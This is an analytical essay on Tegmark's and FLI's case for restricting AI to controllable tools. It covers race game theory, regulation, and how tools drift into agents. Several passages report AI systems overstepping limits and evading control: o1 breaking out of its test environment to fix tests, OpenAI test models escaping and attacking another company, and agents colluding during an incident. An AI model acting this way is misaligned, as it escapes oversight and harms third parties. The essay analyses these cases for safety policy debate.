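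Tegmark's newer version of the argument is less convincing. In an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, summarised in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he described superintelligence as a new species rather than merely a tool, because a species is something that preserves its complexity and copies itself. Computer worms also copy themselves, but nobody expects them to take control of the planet. His example of data centres is better. If superintelligent robots wanted to cover California with data centres, people defending their homes would be in the way, and the robots could harm them without intending to destroy humanity.

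Critics reply that workable plans for control exist. Tegmark had challenged readers to publish one and said that companies claiming to have a secret plan were lying, since even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner knew how to control its AGI. Noosphere89, the commenter who had doubted Tegmark's reliance on formal proof, responded with a plan to produce large amounts of synthetic data that illustrate human values and train the model on them early, before it is capable enough to fool its evaluators. Developers could also use the data to define an explicit reward for the model to pursue. He added that researchers have many approaches to try and need only one to work.

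Tegmark answered that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or numerical bound on the risk. He pointed out that talented researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked for years on how to keep a self-improving AI aligned and had not solved the problem. Noosphere89 thought their failure was weak evidence about anyone else's chances, because they had chosen poor methods and hardly tested them.

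Tegmark's answer does not refute this plan, since a plan can work without a number attached. But it does put the burden of proof in the right place, because a mistake could be permanent. One good method among many is also useful only if the company that reaches AGI first has chosen it and can tell that it works. Even people who worry about the same risks disagree about the companies' own plans. Some accuse Anthropic of intending to hand power over to AI, while Mowshowitz thinks it has no plan at all.

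### The entente and the suicide race

Even if AGI is uncontrollable, a country might build it for fear that a rival will do so first. Amodei's "entente" strategy from October 2024 starts from that fear. Democracies would scale up quickly to gain a lead, then use it to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits ("the carrot") to countries that supported them. Their adversaries would eventually be isolated and give up competing, in what Amodei hoped could be an "eternal 1991".

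Tegmark objects that scaling up quickly almost guarantees China will do the same and both sides will cut corners on safety. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which the machine takes control even from the winner. Nextgov quotes him as saying that no government, "including the Chinese government", has an incentive to build something that would take away all its power.

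Whether that is true depends on the stakes. Tegmark gives no figures, so the ones used here are purely illustrative. Each country loses 100 if AI takes over, gains 10 if it wins the race, and loses 20 if its rival wins. If either country races, the probability of a takeover is 0.5. If both race and there is no takeover, each is equally likely to win. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45. If only its rival races, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−20) = −60. If both race, each country's expected payoff is −50 + 0.5 × (−5) = −52.5, where −5 is the average of gaining 10 and losing 20.

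| The country | Its rival | Takeover risk always 0.5 | Takeover risk 0.3 with one racer, 0.5 with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Abstains | −45 | −23 |
| Abstains | Races | −60 | −44 |
| Races | Races | −52.5 | −52.5 |

With a constant risk of 0.5, both countries do best if nobody races, and neither gains by racing alone. But a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, since −52.5 is better than −60. If the rival races with probability q, racing has an expected payoff of −45 − 7.5q and abstaining has one of −60q, so racing is better only if q is above about 0.86. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side holds back as long as it is reasonably confident that the other will too, so inspections are valuable because they can provide that confidence.

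Tegmark's case is strongest if a second country joining the race increases the danger, as it would if competition made both sides take less care over safety. Suppose the risk is 0.3 with one country racing and 0.5 with two. Then, even without a treaty or trust in its rival, a country does better to abstain when the rival is certain to race, because its expected payoff is −44 if it abstains and −52.5 if it races.

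This result depends on how risky governments believe racing is. A government expects to gain from racing alone if it puts the risk below 1 in 11 (about 9%), because the likely gain of 10 then outweighs the unlikely loss of 100. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5–25%, a range that includes that threshold.

How bad it would be to lose matters as much. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei fears permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. If a rival's win is worth −100 instead of −20, then against a rival that is certain to race, abstaining is worth −100 and racing −72.5, even though a second racer adds to the danger. The fearful country therefore races. Tegmark replied that even someone who fears dictatorship more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He thought both countries could keep building controllable AI while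 nuclear deterrence still discouraged either from trying to conquer the other. That is a good answer to anyone who accepts that AGI is uncontrollable, but Amodei's strategy assumes that the democracies will keep control of what they build.

### Drug approval as a model

Tegmark expects countries to stop AGI through ordinary regulation. He argues that the United States and China could each adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and that AGI would remain unapproved until it met them. The two countries would later harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. In Lisbon he also compared AGI to human cloning, arguing that a country can get useful AI without permitting AGI, just as it can get vaccines without permitting cloning.

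The comparison is a good argument for making companies prove their case, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a drug regulator gets its figures from trials, and a failed drug trial harms only the people in it, whereas a failed trial of AGI could harm everyone. Tegmark partly answers this by citing research that could cause a pandemic, where safety rules cover development as well as sale. The second weakness, which the analogy to child labour shares, is enforcement. An American ban on AGI does not protect Americans from AGI built in China. Tegmark needs the two governments to act at roughly the same time, and one commenter on his essay objected that the winning move is therefore "agreement", which is much harder than "not to play".

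### What governments and companies did in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they would hold a bilateral dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that both sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement from the talks included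 that agreement.

Tegmark was right that China's leaders would see loss of control as their own problem. But he expected national standards to come before cooperation, and the two governments started with cooperation. Neither has promised to stop short of AGI. Talks and an incident channel may lower each side's estimate of q in the example, but only if each can check what the other is doing.

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals are a long way from "scaling quickly", but they are also far from FLI's position, because the wait would end whether or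 not anyone had learned to control the model, and Amodei still opposes a general pause.

OpenAI followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

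OpenAI's argument for shared rules fits the assurance game well. The company says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants rules that keep cautious companies from falling behind. This is some evidence that a race can slow down, and that the people in it would like others to slow down too. But OpenAI's limits concern how far AI may go beyond human ability, so they would allow a company to build the AGI that Tegmark wants to prevent.

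## Whether tools can be kept apart from agents

FLI's plan works only if companies can keep selling tools for decades without turning them into agents, and critics of tool AI have long argued that they can't. If the critics are right, tool AI in Karnofsky's sense won't last, because by his definition a system that acts by itself isn't a tool. Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tools, so he can accept agents as long as people control them. The objection still matters to him, because FLI's standards and Aguirre's diagram both treat autonomy as part of what makes a system hard to control.

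### Why companies turn tools into agents

Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as calculating which action would best achieve some result, but only an agent then takes that action. He found this reassuring, since programmers could set almost any software to show its answer instead of acting on it. But they can just as easily set it to act. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that programmers will want to do so because agents get more done and learn better.

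Agents get more done than tools because people are slow. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, half of it spent by a person and half by a program. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 55 minutes, and the person accounts for 50 of them, so removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by taking people out. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm can't be profitable if it has many people approving trades.

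People may also stop improving the results of the tools they work with. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

The argument about learning is that a system that can act can look for the examples it needs, while one that studies a fixed set of data is limited to what the set contains. A program could learn very little about gripping from a file of random robot-arm movements, because almost none of them would be successful grips. A program that controls the arm can keep trying variations on its best attempt. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

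Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof holds for performance, but it leaves out accidents, which are the reason for preferring tools.

The learning argument is also a weaker objection to FLI's case than it first appears. Aguirre's use of AlphaGo as an example of a tool is fair, because in training it only made moves on a simulated board. A program can choose its own training examples, or set how long it computes, without any power over the outside world. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit Branwen describes and still sell a system that only answers questions.

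The economic argument is harder to answer. The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win in the market despite the advantages of agents, but AI companies have since moved toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the change, but expects "the pressure will always be there".

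FLI wants to change companies' financial incentives. Under the liability scheme in Keep The Future Human, building or running an AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and the company would have to pay for any harm even if it had been careful. Suppose an agent earns $50 million a year more than the tool it replaces, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep the tool. But a company with only $2 billion to lose has an expected cost of just $20 million a year, and would switch to the agent. Liability is a good way to handle ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the catastrophes that worry Tegmark most, so he needs rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

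### Tools that help to build agents

Tamsin Leake raised a different problem in a comment on *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that people can use a tool they control to help build an AI that nobody controls. Leake wrote that a benign superassistant is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" too, while allowing more limited ones that could still be incredibly helpful. He asked which standards Leake would propose, saying that many politicians would like to know.

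His reply works reasonably well for the public, because a company can train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use it. Aguirre points out in Keep The Future Human that these safeguards fail once a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, because users can remove them, so he wants strict limits on such releases. But the company's own engineers have the unrestricted version and the most to gain from building an agent, so only rules on development would constrain them.

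People can turn a language model into an agent without a superassistant. A short program can prompt the model for the next step, carry it out, feed the result back and repeat. Nobody can stop people from writing such a program, so regulators would have to control access to highly capable models, which people can't easily build themselves.

An older forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes how a tool AI might recommend its own conversion into an agent. Someone asks the AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources and may well be the most effective, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. The AI can give this answer without wanting power, and its owner can refuse. But an owner with competitors will often be tempted to accept, which leads back to Branwen's economic argument.

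### Where general assistants belong

Hardly anyone would deny that AlphaFold is a tool, but OpenAI's o1-preview, released a month before Tegmark's essay, is much harder to classify. The commenter Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked how anyone could guarantee its safety and thought that calling it tool AI was "a bit of a stretch". He added that one could still argue that o1-preview was too weak to do great harm, but that this argument would fail for its successors.

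o1-preview passes Karnofsky's older and apparently stricter test, because it answered questions and left all action to the user. Aguirre would probably allow it too, since he sees huge value in general AI systems that are "passive" oracles. It fails only Tegmark's definition, because nobody had quantified its risk.

If Tegmark excludes such models, he gives up the personal tutors he promised and much of the help that scientists now get from AI. If he includes them, people will be relying on answers they often can't check. Branwen notes that a person who reviews every answer can still miss a dangerous one, and that people check less as they come to trust a system. An accurate answer can also leave out the one drawback its reader would have cared about.

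A model that only answers questions in a chat window may behave differently once it has a computer to use. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that o1 once broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether o1 is a tool without saying what it is connected to. Regulators would have to classify the model together with its permissions, which companies often change.

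### How OpenAI's products gained autonomy

OpenAI went from a chatbot to personal agents in three and a half years.

| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Reply to a user's message |
| February 2025 | Deep research, built on o3 | Search the web for up to half an hour and write a report |
| April 2025 | o3 in ChatGPT | Decide when to search the web, run code or analyse images while answering |
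| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operate a virtual computer, click through websites and fill in forms |
| September 2026 | Dots | Browse, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, without waiting for a request |

GPT-4 was not autonomous by FLI's test, and Dots clearly is. It is much less clear where the line falls between them. FLI listed o3 as weak in autonomy in February 2025, the same month OpenAI began selling a version of it that could carry out a long research task from a single request. The label was reasonable for o3 as a model that answers questions, but OpenAI made that version more autonomous by training it to browse and giving it a browser.

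Drift of this kind is the hardest of these problems for FLI, because a company can move from tools to agents without ever deciding to. Each update is a modest improvement on a product people already use. With Dots, users even partly decide how agentic the product is, since how much an agent can do depends on which accounts they connect.

The best reply is that regulators should approve changes as well as products. Aviation, Tegmark's favourite model, already works this way, but its regulators can miss important changes. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the nose down without properly informing the regulator. Two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have to catch similar changes in products that companies update far more often than aircraft. FLI's test makes this harder because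 it rates autonomy only as strong or weak. A limit on how many actions a system may take between human approvals would be easier to check.

### Capable systems made from limited parts

Aguirre wants to get the abilities of a general agent without building one. He proposes composite systems, in which people monitor how limited components work together. Some of the components could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI.

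Human review makes this approach attractive, but the time it takes is the main drawback. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each taking the machine one minute, and a person needs five minutes to review a step. With every step reviewed, the job takes 600 minutes instead of 100. If people review only the five most important decisions, it takes 125, which many companies could accept. Aguirre asks for something closer to the second arrangement, since he wants people to keep the "key important decisions". But someone has to know in advance which five decisions matter most, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.

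Tegmark himself worries that research on controlling hybrid systems has barely begun, which is a reason to doubt the whole approach. Aguirre could answer that his components are weaker and that people can read the messages between them. This is a real advantage over a single large model, but it would last only if developers resisted commercial pressure to use stronger components and fewer reviewers.

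The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who signed both of FLI's recent statements, would remove the goals instead. He and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in June of that year he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, with FLI among its funders. The system would have two parts, neither of which would try to bring about any outcome. One would propose theories that explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories, attaching a probability to each answer.

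Bengio also wants to use the system as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI assigns 90% probability to a theory that implies a 0.1% chance of harm and 10% to a rival theory that implies a 20% chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so a rule that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. A system that used only the more likely theory would allow it. This comes closer to Tegmark's demand for numbers than most proposals do, but the estimate depends on the quality of the theories. It will be too low if the system fails to generate the theory on which the action is dangerous.

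If LawZero can build a competitive version of Scientist AI, it will be a good answer to the claim that a very capable system must have goals of its own. But a user could still make an agent from it by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and having another program carry out each answer. Its use as a guardrail also assumes, realistically, that other companies will be running agents, so it would make agents safer without replacing them.

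### A future with tool AI

In its "Tool AI Pathway", the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, imagines success as a world up to 2035 in which powerful AI has limited agency. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario in 2025 after interviewing experts including Aguirre. The institute's announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents it and a companion scenario as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

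The scenario depends on developers focusing on systems that assist people, even though systems that act alone would often sell better. It also depends on governments dealing with the economic effects, because tools can displace workers too. In one of its proposals, national and regional funds would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. That is encouraging for FLI but not strong evidence, since the institute chose the interviewees and Aguirre was one of them. A commenter on the announcement had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a ban on AI agents got one vote out of 39. The commenter conceded that the question implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as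 an interim solution that would let people build AGI later, when they were better prepared. The results are compatible, since many people like the idea of using tools for now but very few want to outlaw agents. FLI needs support for a position in between, restricting agents until their makers can show that people control them.

### Rogue AI or human error

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Tegmark debated the incident in a New York Post video with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the incident showed rogue AI or human error. Tegmark's view is clear from the title of the podcast episode he recorded for FLI in November, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal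 About Losing Control*.

Etzioni has argued a version of the opposing case for years. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes his complaint that the popular dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared fearing that AI will pursue its own purposes to fearing that a calculator will start making its own calculations. FLI's case for tool AI depends on the same distinction. Aguirre draws intelligence and autonomy as separate circles because he thinks people can have one without the other. Etzioni concluded in 2014 that there was little to fear, but companies have since worked hard to combine intelligence and autonomy.

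Even if human error was to blame for the escape, OpenAI's models would not be tools in Tegmark's sense, because a system that escapes whenever someone configures a test badly is not under reliable control. An aircraft's safety record likewise includes crashes caused by pilots and mechanics. The cause does affect the remedy. Better test environments might be enough if careless engineers were the problem, but if training had made the models prone to break out, a stronger barrier would only postpone the next attempt. Both explanations could be true, since the escape required the models to attempt it and people to leave a way out.

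The two men agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access is useful however "tool" is defined. An agent that can read a calendar but cannot spend money can do less damage than one with every password, and an inspector can check its permissions without determining the model's goals.

### Superintelligence as a new species

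Tegmark told Keating in October 2026 that superintelligence was a new species rather than just a tool, InternetUA reports. He also cited the messages that AI agents exchanged during the summer's incident. The agents had found one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and quarrelled. He compared humanity's prospects under superintelligent machines with those of animals under humans, who keep horses because they are useful or pleasant and kill ants that get in the way.

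The remark was less of a change than it sounds. Tegmark had already written in *The Hopium Wars* that Alan Turing thought of advanced AI as something like a new species smarter than humans, and that it would take over by default unless someone found a way to prevent it. Both times he meant machines that nobody knows how to control, which his definition of tool AI excludes.

The word "species" fits Tegmark's definition badly, because sheep and wheat are species and farmers control both. If control is what makes something a tool, a superintelligence that copies itself could still be one as long as people could reliably stop it. Tegmark allowed for this in 2024 when he wrote of "controllable tool AGI". If he now means that superintelligence could never be a tool, then no safety case or proof could qualify it as one, and FLI should be asking for a permanent ban instead of one that scientists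 and the public can lift.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They call it a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Tegmark also wants people to keep control of AI, but he thinks they will lose it unless governments stop companies from building some kinds of AI. A company that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor would see no reason to stop building them.
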